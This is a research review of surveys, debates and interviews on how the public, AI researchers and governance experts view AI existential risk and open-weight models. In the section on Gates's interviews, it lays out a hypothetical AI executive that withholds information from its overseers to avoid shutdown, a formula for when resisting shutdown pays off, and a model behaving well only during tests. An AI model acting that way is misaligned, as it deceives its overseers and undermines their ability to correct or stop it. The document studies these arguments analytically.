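Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, but some of them may still want governments to reduce AI risk. Respondents also often named climate change as a competing priority. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43 percent named other priorities, compared with 28 percent of older respondents.

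People who said "not yet" often treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry now. More evidence that a future system could be dangerous might not persuade them. They would need a reason to think preparation has to start early.

Rethink Priorities warns that all of these reasons may be rationalisations. A respondent might dislike alarming talk but write "climate change" because it sounds like a better reason. Or she might have three objections and mention only one, so even a perfect answer to it would not change her mind. To find out whether answering an objection changes opinions, researchers would have to rebut it for a random half of the people who raise it and see whether that half comes to agree more than the other half.

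### Live audiences

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About 67 percent of the audience supported the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against it, so LeCun and Mitchell won by that measure, although roughly 64 percent still supported the motion.

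In a note on the result, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. The swing can't show that, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out:

swing = share who switched to supporting the motion − share who switched to opposing it

If 10 percent had switched to supporting it and 13 percent to opposing it, the swing would also have been −3 points, but 23 percent of the audience would have changed their minds.

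Even the 3-point change is doubtful, because the two votes may have come from partly different groups. According to comments under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the voting failed at the end of the evening, and some people may not have followed up by email. Prominent AI researchers were also on both sides, so the result can't show how an audience treats someone from outside the field.

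Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a more favourable reception at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the book with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people present anonymously estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

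The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. Some listeners may have given higher answers because they felt this was expected at such an event.

People who had previously heard only a little about the arguments changed their views the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who rated their familiarity as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The survey measured familiarity with arguments for existential risk, not training in machine learning, so the ten could have included campaigners as well as engineers. They had probably heard most of Soares's case before.

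## What do AI researchers and software engineers think about open release and AI risk?

AI researchers are much more optimistic about AI than the public, and most of those in the largest survey of the field want advanced models to be open source. Very few of them name extinction as their greatest worry, although in a separate survey many researchers gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Less is known about software engineers' views, because surveys tend to ask them which tools they use. These are all standing opinions, and the next section covers how researchers respond to particular risk arguments.

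### The largest survey of researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 researchers, run from University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024. The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, picked 99,516 at random and emailed them. The published response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3 percent of those invited.

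Most respondents (77 percent) worked in universities or research organisations, and 71 percent had a PhD. A quarter worked in the United States and 8 percent in China. The survey was available only in English.

Some of the questions came from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, so the two sets of answers can be roughly compared.

| View of AI | Researchers worldwide, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
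|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

When asked whether the risks or the benefits are greater, about 15 percent of the public and 4 percent of researchers chose neither. Excluding them, a third of the public and 9 percent of researchers think the risks are greater, so indecision doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. Nationality probably doesn't either, since British researchers answered much like the others.

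The two groups agree more about what could go wrong. From a list of possible harms, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77, 65 and 59 percent of researchers chose these harms, respectively. Four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should. Tech Brew cautions that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers may have changed their minds since then.

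According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, attributing its doubts to a lack of knowledge. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Researchers with these views might be quick to dismiss arguments from outside the field. But they could also think most people misunderstand AI and still listen to a virologist about viruses, which the UCL team didn't ask about.

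### What the 3 percent finding means

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers, or about 126 people. Larger shares worried about malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent), the effect on jobs (7.1 percent) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4 percent).

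These figures depend on how the team divided the categories. It counted existential risk (3 percent) separately from alignment and control, or whether AI systems will do what people intend (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). If no answer was counted twice, these categories add up to 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. Some of those people weren't thinking of a catastrophe, so 12 percent overestimates concern about existential risk, but 3 percent may underestimate it. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions the larger group worried about control.

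The low response rate matters less here than it might seem. Suppose that people who worry most about existential risk are k times as likely to reply as other researchers. If q is their share of the replies, their share of all the researchers invited is

true share = q / (q + k(1 − q))

With 3.4 percent of respondents naming existential risk as their greatest worry, the true share would be 1.7 percent if people with that worry were twice as likely as others to reply. If they were half as likely, it would be 6.6 percent, still a minority.

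The question allowed only one worry, though, so researchers named extinction only if it worried them more than anything else about AI. Their answers don't show how likely they think extinction is, and the other 97 percent may still think it possible and worth preventing. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to concluding otherwise when they write that only 3 percent of researchers "prioritise existential risks".

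The share of researchers who name extinction as their biggest concern about AI doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, but she names misinformation because she is nearly certain that AI will spread false information during the next election. Ben puts extinction at only 1 percent but names it because nobody could recover from it. A field of researchers like Ben would all name extinction, yet their average estimate of its likelihood would be lower than in a field of researchers like Ana, where nobody would name it.

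### Putting a probability on catastrophe

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in full. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

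These numbers are compatible with UCL's 3 percent. If both surveys describe the same population, and 38 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, then at least 34 percent of researchers do so but name something else as their greatest worry. They might name a harm that is more likely, sooner or closer to their own work.

Many researchers seem to see both serious dangers and great benefits in AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41 percent rated both AI's risks and its benefits as high, compared with 21 percent of the public. Someone who holds both views can appear optimistic in one survey and alarmed in another.

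Critics have objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that many were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

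Dietterich's point about the assumption is a good one where it applies. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance of such a machine, and a 10 percent chance of extinction if it exists, puts the overall chance from that machine at 5 percent:

0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05

But the question about extinction or disempowerment doesn't include the assumption, and its median was still 5 percent.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Expertise in training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting humanity's future, so the 5 percent estimate is weak evidence of how likely extinction is. It is better evidence of what researchers believe, although some may have made up a number on the spot, as members of the public do when pollsters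 ask about unfamiliar policies.

Each team also asked a question that suited its interests, though both sets of answers may be sincere. AI Impacts is particularly interested in existential risk. The UCL researchers work in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other, and they present their result as a "corrective" to AI safety's attention to speculative dangers.

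An advocate who tells AI researchers that extinction is the field's main worry will probably meet disagreement. The evidence better supports saying that many researchers consider it a real possibility. Neither survey result shows what researchers think about open weights.

### Should researchers share trained models?

Before chatbots became popular, the debate over open release was largely about publication norms, the unwritten rules on what scientists should share and when. OpenAI tested those rules in 2019 by first releasing only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing possible malicious use. It published the full model eight months later.

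In September and October of that year, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people invited, 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent judged how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, chosen at random from seven.

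Eighty-four percent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. Only 22 percent thought the same of the trained model, the lowest figure for any of the seven parts. Each person saw only three parts, so at most about 225 people judged the trained model, and the margin of error is about 5 points. The 62-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The other 78 percent may still have favored sharing models, because the six-level scale included options for encouraging researchers to share and for requiring a very strong reason not to. On average, respondents wanted sharing of code, training data and trained models to be encouraged but not compulsory. Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers.

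Fifty-nine percent of respondents also agreed (20 percent strongly, 39 percent somewhat) that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, a serious discussion of the ethical implications before releasing work that might do harm. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it prioritised more, were more likely to agree. The proposal didn't cover what should happen if a review raised concerns, so a supporter could still believe that the authors should make the final decision about publishing.

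The answers suggest that many researchers in 2019 saw openness as a good default that could have exceptions. People who want developers to test a model before publishing its weights hold a similar view today. But most trained models in 2019 did one narrow task, and few respondents were probably thinking of a system that could write working attack code. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents had, on average, published less influential work than people who didn't reply, and were more likely to be academics.

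Five years later, the UCL team asked more directly whether respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and most did. This is the best evidence of researchers' opinion on open release because the sample is large and the statement is about the most capable models.

But the team left "open-source" undefined because people in the field disagree about what it means. Some respondents probably had downloadable weights in mind, and others the strict sense of the term. The statement also didn't mention any risk or safety test, so the responses don't distinguish people who want every model published from those who want developers to publish only models that pass such a test.

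Many of the same researchers worry about malicious use, the danger that critics of open weights emphasise most. It was the most common answer to the question about their greatest worry. It was also hard to distinguish from misuse, for which the team's example is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Together, the two categories make up as much as a fifth of the answers. Karanam notes, however, that few people described a specific use, and someone worried about fake videos would have less reason to restrict weights than someone worried about bioweapons.

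Researchers also have reasons to want openness that have little to do with safety. Most thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. A few said their greatest worry was the cost of computing, or that the most advanced research no longer happens in universities. For an academic who can't afford to train a large model, public weights may be the only way to study one closely. Researchers therefore have their own interest in open release, just as closed-model companies have an interest in restricting it.

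### Governance experts

Specialists in AI governance, who study how companies and governments should manage the technology, have given more cautious answers. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what AGI labs should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide range of mental tasks. The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which was then publishing its Llama models.

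One of the 50 statements was that these companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is safe enough. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer was 1.3. Seven of the 51 respondents (13.7 percent) disagreed, and only two other statements drew more disagreement.

The condition makes the statement easy to accept. Enthusiasts for open models who think developers can usually demonstrate safety could agree with it, as could sceptics who think developers never can. Schuett and colleagues originally called the item "No open-sourcing" and later renamed it "no unsafe open-sourcing" to prevent misunderstanding. The statement does place the burden of proof on the developer, whereas many supporters of open release would place it on whoever wants to restrict a model.

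Other answers in the survey are harder to reconcile with open weights. Nobody disagreed that companies should check customers' identities and put appropriate safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment, such as limits on who can use them. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should closely monitor how people use their systems. A developer can't do any of this reliably for a model that people run on their own computers. The same is true of the off switch that the public supported. Perhaps the seven who objected to the statement on open-sourcing had closed models in mind when they answered the other questions.

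Schuett and colleagues picked 92 experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they were likely to choose people they already knew. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs. The results show what prominent people in a small field thought in 2023, when that field was already concerned about dangerous models. They aren't directly comparable with the UCL results, which come from researchers of all kinds.

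A stricter policy may divide experts more. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) mentions a 2025 poll by the website YouCongress in which AI experts split over whether to ban future open-source models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. He doesn't say who the experts were or how the site found them, so the poll doesn't show how common each view is.

### What engineers say about the tools they use

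Software engineers often decide whether a company builds its product on an open or a closed model, and most surveys treat them as customers. The consulting firm McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers for *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025). More than three-quarters expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next few years, and 62 percent were concerned about its cybersecurity.

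These answers are about business decisions. An engineer who worries about the security of an open model is probably thinking of her employer's systems and data, and she may have no opinion on whether the release helps criminals. She may also use a model without approving of its release, because refusing to use the weights once they are public protects nobody.

The sponsors also had interests, since McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and Mozilla campaigns for open-source software. Senior people at companies that already use AI are also not typical of software developers in general. The same caution applies to a 2025 survey of over 1,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that licenses its content to AI companies.

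Academic surveys have included few engineers. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited 336 people through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, but only 33 worked in the AI industry. These 33 weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points.

Loakman and Lin grouped industry workers and academics together as practitioners and asked about subjects such as art, consciousness and copyright. Thirty-one percent of practitioners thought that companies should be able to train models on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4 percent of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners' careers may benefit from easier access to data. A similar career interest could also affect their views on open weights, which make their work easier, but nobody has tested this.

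### How deepfake developers see their responsibility

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed developers of an open-source program for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos that can put one person's face on another's body. People use such software for films and jokes, but also to make pornography of women without their consent. The developers knew about the harmful uses, and drew on three ideas to explain why they saw their responsibility as limited.

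One of the developers' arguments was Freedom 0, the free software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Under this principle, forbidding a harmful use in the licence makes the software less free. Another argument was that technology is neutral, so responsibility lies with the person who misuses it. The developers also saw the technology as inevitable because somebody else would build it if they stopped.

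The claim of inevitability is about marginal risk, so evidence about the quality and ease of use of the alternatives can support or weaken it. Freedom 0 and neutrality are claims about rights and blame. A developer who relies on them could accept every figure in a risk assessment and still publish, so better figures alone may not persuade that developer.

AI researchers in general seem less willing to leave all responsibility with users. In the UCL survey, two-thirds agreed that the creators of an AI system are accountable for its effects once people use it. However, this is easier to accept in a survey than when one's own project is at issue, and the phrase "people who create AI systems" may have made respondents think of large companies.

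The interviews took place before powerful open-weight language models were widely available, and they covered one project with an obvious potential for abuse. They show how some open-source developers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. A developer of medical software, for example, might think about misuse differently.

### Groups that nobody has sampled properly

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of either software engineers or people who fine-tune and share open models whether companies should publish the weights of highly capable models. The second group, which includes people who remove safeguards, would know better than most how much work it takes to modify a model and who downloads the modified versions.

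The surveys also largely miss researchers in China. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but only 8 percent of UCL's respondents who named a country worked in China, and Zhang and colleagues had very few responses from there. Employees of the leading AI companies appear mainly in Schuett and colleagues' hand-picked group of 25. None of these surveys treats security engineers as a separate group, although they have to deal with attacks and may also depend on open models for defence. A later section covers biosecurity specialists' forecasts about AI and biological weapons.

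Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, but even for this group, the evidence on open weights consists of two survey questions. One, from 2019, asked about sharing trained models, and the other, from 2024, did not define "open-source". Neither asked whether a model with a specific capability, such as finding flaws in hospital software, should be public.

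## How do AI researchers respond when risk arguments are put to them?

The surveys in the previous section recorded what AI researchers already thought. The largest attempt to learn how they respond to risk arguments is a set of 97 interviews from early 2022, in which more than half of the researchers accepted each of two standard arguments for AI risk at some point in the conversation. In a later survey, experts read short texts on the subject, and in a debate project, forecasters argued about it for eight weeks. Opinions changed little in either. All three projects were about AI risk in general, and none presented participants with an argument about open weights.

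### The two arguments in the interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford with a doctorate in computational cognitive science, conducted the interviews in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates drew 92 of the 97 researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. The median age of the 97 was 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

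Gates recruited people by email, offered to pay them and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes. The emails asked for views on AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety, so they shouldn't have attracted only people who already cared about it. But few people replied, and Gates says this biased the sample towards friendly people.

One of the arguments, called the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive with instructions to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers don't know how to turn all of that into a mathematical objective, so the AI may pursue a slightly different goal.

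The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or restricted. In the example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they decide based on a one-page memo, so it leaves out information that might make them refuse. Researchers call this incentive instrumental because nobody programmed the system to avoid being shut down, but staying switched on helps it achieve some other goal.

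A simple formula (not one that Gates used) shows why the goal itself hardly matters:

gain from avoiding shutdown = s × V − c

Here s is the chance that people will shut the system down if it doesn't resist, V is the value its objective assigns to finishing the task, and c is the value it gives up by resisting. If s × V is larger than c, the system does better by resisting, whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes.

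### How many accepted them

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58 percent) called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 (60 percent) called it valid at some point.

Anyone who ever called an argument valid was counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. Without them, no more than 37 of the 95 researchers (39 percent) consistently accepted it. The same calculation for the shutdown argument leaves at most 40 of 91 (44 percent). It is therefore safer to describe researchers as split than to say most agreed.

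Fewer researchers accepted both arguments. The share among academics was 44 percent. Researchers in companies were slightly less receptive, but the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers could also accept both arguments without expecting a catastrophe. Neither argument mentions extinction, and a researcher could agree that there is a danger but think it small or manageable. Seventeen people said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than a system with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Those are minimum figures, since Gates did not ask everyone to make the comparison.

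The sorting of answers was fairly rough. One assistant, who knew what the study was about, did most of it, and Gates did not check every answer. A few answers could have gone into another category, but probably not enough to turn a split into a consensus.

### What the objectors said

Many researchers who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem as a normal part of developing AI. Others said that designers would choose a better objective, that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that a system doesn't need to be perfectly aligned to be safe. Another common reply was that humans have alignment problems too.

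The comparison with humans has some force. A company's executives don't want exactly what its shareholders want, but companies manage this with contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal. Similar controls might work on an AI system with no more power than an executive. The comparison is weaker for a system that can outwit its auditors, so the underlying disagreement is about how capable AI systems will become and how much power people will give them.

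The testing objection depends on the shutdown argument. If a system can gain by avoiding shutdown, it can also gain by behaving well in a test, just as the AI chief executive gained by writing a misleading memo. Someone who relies on testing therefore needs a reason to think that systems won't have this incentive, or that testers would recognise the good behaviour as deceptive.

Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers would not create a loss function with this effect. A loss function scores a system's mistakes during training. They also said that people or other AI systems would keep watch. In terms of the earlier formula, a better loss function would make the system value its task in a way that left it nothing to lose from being shut down, and oversight would raise c until resistance was no longer worthwhile.

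Both replies accept part of the argument. A researcher who says that designers will remove the incentive agrees that it exists. She and an AI safety researcher may disagree only about how hard it is to remove and whether companies will do it in time.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a later survey in which researchers expressed some similar doubts in their own words. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) One respondent wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that is also true of future systems, the shutdown argument does not apply to them. Another said that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A third complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and a fourth found "no evidence,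 just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The respondents mostly objected to the arguments' premises and did not dismiss anyone for lacking technical standing. However, Field published only a selection of the answers, so their tone may not be typical.

### An objection that time has tested

Researchers responded differently to the arguments depending on whether they expected very capable AI at all. Seventy-three of the 97 (75 percent) said at some point that humanity would develop AI able to do all current human jobs. About a third of them thought it would take less than 50 years, and 40 percent said 50 to 200 years. Some gave more than one answer.

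Twenty-one researchers said only that it would never happen, usually because they couldn't see it coming from current progress in AI. That was in early 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gates's own example of recent progress was GPT-3, which could translate a little and write some code. These researchers were less likely to accept either argument.

All the interview percentages therefore date from before most people had used a capable chatbot. Since then, the objection that AI progress is slow has probably lost more supporters than the others. Better chatbots don't refute the claim that engineers will fix alignment problems as they arise, and some researchers may see them as evidence for it.

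Even in 2022, nine of the thirty people who said at some point that advanced AI would never happen also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after they had said never. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have been willing to answer a hypothetical question.

### What "a lasting effect" means

In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, mainly to ask permission to publish their transcripts. The email also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 percent) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15 percent) said they had done something new at work.

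So few people ignored the email that they could barely affect the result. If all four had answered no, the share would be 49 percent, and if all four had answered yes, it would be 53 percent. Gates did not email the other 11 interviewees, who had already agreed to publication. Counting them as well, the possible range is 43 to 59 percent.

The people who ignored the original invitation are a bigger problem, and there were many more of them. The 51 percent figure covers only researchers who were willing to talk to a stranger about AI for most of an hour, and those who ignored the invitation might be less open to persuasion.

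The question was also vague. A researcher could answer yes because she now accepted an argument, had found a better reason to reject it, or thought about the subject more often. The results fit this broader reading. Of the 47 follow-up respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 percent reported a lasting effect. Among the other 35, the figure works out to 60 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if "lasting effect" meant "I was persuaded", we would expect the first group to report it more often.

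At the end of the interview, Gates also asked some people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said they had. That 41 percent is too high an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. But seven of the 19 people who had said no and later replied to the email also reported a lasting effect.

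All of these answers are self-reports to Gates, who had conducted the interviews, and some researchers may have said yes to be polite. Gates didn't ask them to rate their beliefs on the same scale before and after the conversation, and had no comparison group of researchers interviewed about something else. The follow-up is good evidence that many researchers remembered the conversation and thought it mattered, but weak evidence about how many became more worried.

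The researchers' later actions don't settle the matter. None of the 12 who reported a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Among the 50 researchers who answered questions about both the alignment argument and working on alignment, nearly seven in ten said no to the work, whether or not they had accepted the argument. Those who declined often said they had other priorities or the wrong skills, which have little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

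The interviewer may also have affected how researchers responded. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) suspects that an interviewer has to be something of an insider, and thinks that being friendly, knowing the field and working at Stanford all helped. Researchers might have been less receptive to a campaigner using the same script, but the study had only one interviewer, so it can't measure any difference.

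### Reading instead of talking

Field tested written arguments in a survey, emailing 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey.

The published breakdown by occupation fits a total of 86 people, not 111. That would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight AI safety researchers and seven others. Comparisons of academics with people in industry or with safety researchers therefore depend on very small groups.

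Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read a text that the survey software chose at random, and rated the statements again. There were four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid AI progress in the near future
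- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk and served as the baseline

After reading the texts, respondents were slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly did better than the others. Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Field suggests that arguments with expert backing are received better than alarming scenarios. The survey can't establish this, because the texts also differ in subject, age and style, and there was only one text of each type.

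The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. The smallest reliably detectable difference between two texts was about 0.84 standard deviations, or about one point on Field's scale of 1 to 5, according to the formula applied earlier to the Chinese experiment on message sources. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand makes somewhat smaller changes detectable, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, so the result rules out little beyond a large change of opinion after five minutes of reading.

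Before reading anything, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total more than 100 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned, and doing so doesn't mean that a respondent is convinced by any particular argument.

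Field groups the beliefs into two views of AI. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved system. Others expected AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive for self-preservation. This suggests that many disagreements about individual arguments come from different views of what an AI system is.

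### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the shutdown argument, or knew it only by name. Twenty-one percent said they knew at least a fair amount about it. (Field's summary wrongly says that only 21 percent had "heard of" it, which leaves out people who had heard of it but knew less.) The alignment problem was much better known, and 47 percent said they knew at least a fair amount about it.

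Respondents who knew these terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

But people who worry about AI risk are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also included AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work partly because they were worried.

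A rough calculation shows how much a few such people could matter. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.) Suppose that familiarity makes no difference among ordinary researchers, but a small group of safety researchers differs from them on both measures. The correlation across the whole sample would then be about

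r ≈ −p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, d₁ is how much less they think the risks are overstated and d₂ is how much more familiar they are with the term, both in standard deviations. From Field's figures, p is about 0.09 and d₁ about 1.4. Field doesn't give a figure for d₂, but if it were 1.5, the result would be −0.17. About eight people could therefore account for most of the published correlation.

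Gates's interviews are a better test because Gates explained the arguments to everyone, so unfamiliarity should matter much less. Even so, 40 of 95 researchers never called the alignment argument valid.

Previous knowledge also made only a modest difference to whether interviewees accepted the alignment argument. Forty-one percent had heard of AI alignment. About 63 percent of that group accepted the argument, compared with about 53 percent (30 people) of those who had not heard of it.

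Both studies suggest that unfamiliarity with the risk arguments tends to accompany scepticism but explains only a small part of it. Some researchers find the arguments reasonable when they first hear them. A large group still disagrees after hearing the arguments explained and understanding them well enough to respond.

In the interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities, which doesn't support the idea that only weak researchers are persuaded. The correlation with university rank was moderate (0.37 in size), but the analysis covered many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

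### Eight weeks of argument

A longer exchange might change a settled opinion if an hour's conversation is too short to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such exchange, held in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and ideally agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published an account of this one, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

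The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and only two were specialists, so this was mostly not a debate between AI researchers.

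The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant. Each estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
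|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank from about 25 points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But many participants said the debate wasn't the reason. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that went the eight weeks without debating, so it's impossible to say how much the arguments contributed.

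The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on some premises. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human mental performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

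The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. In a hypothetical five-step argument, someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). Someone who also finds every step plausible, but gives each only 50 percent, should give the conclusion 3 percent, about a tenth as much.

### What might have moved them

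The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

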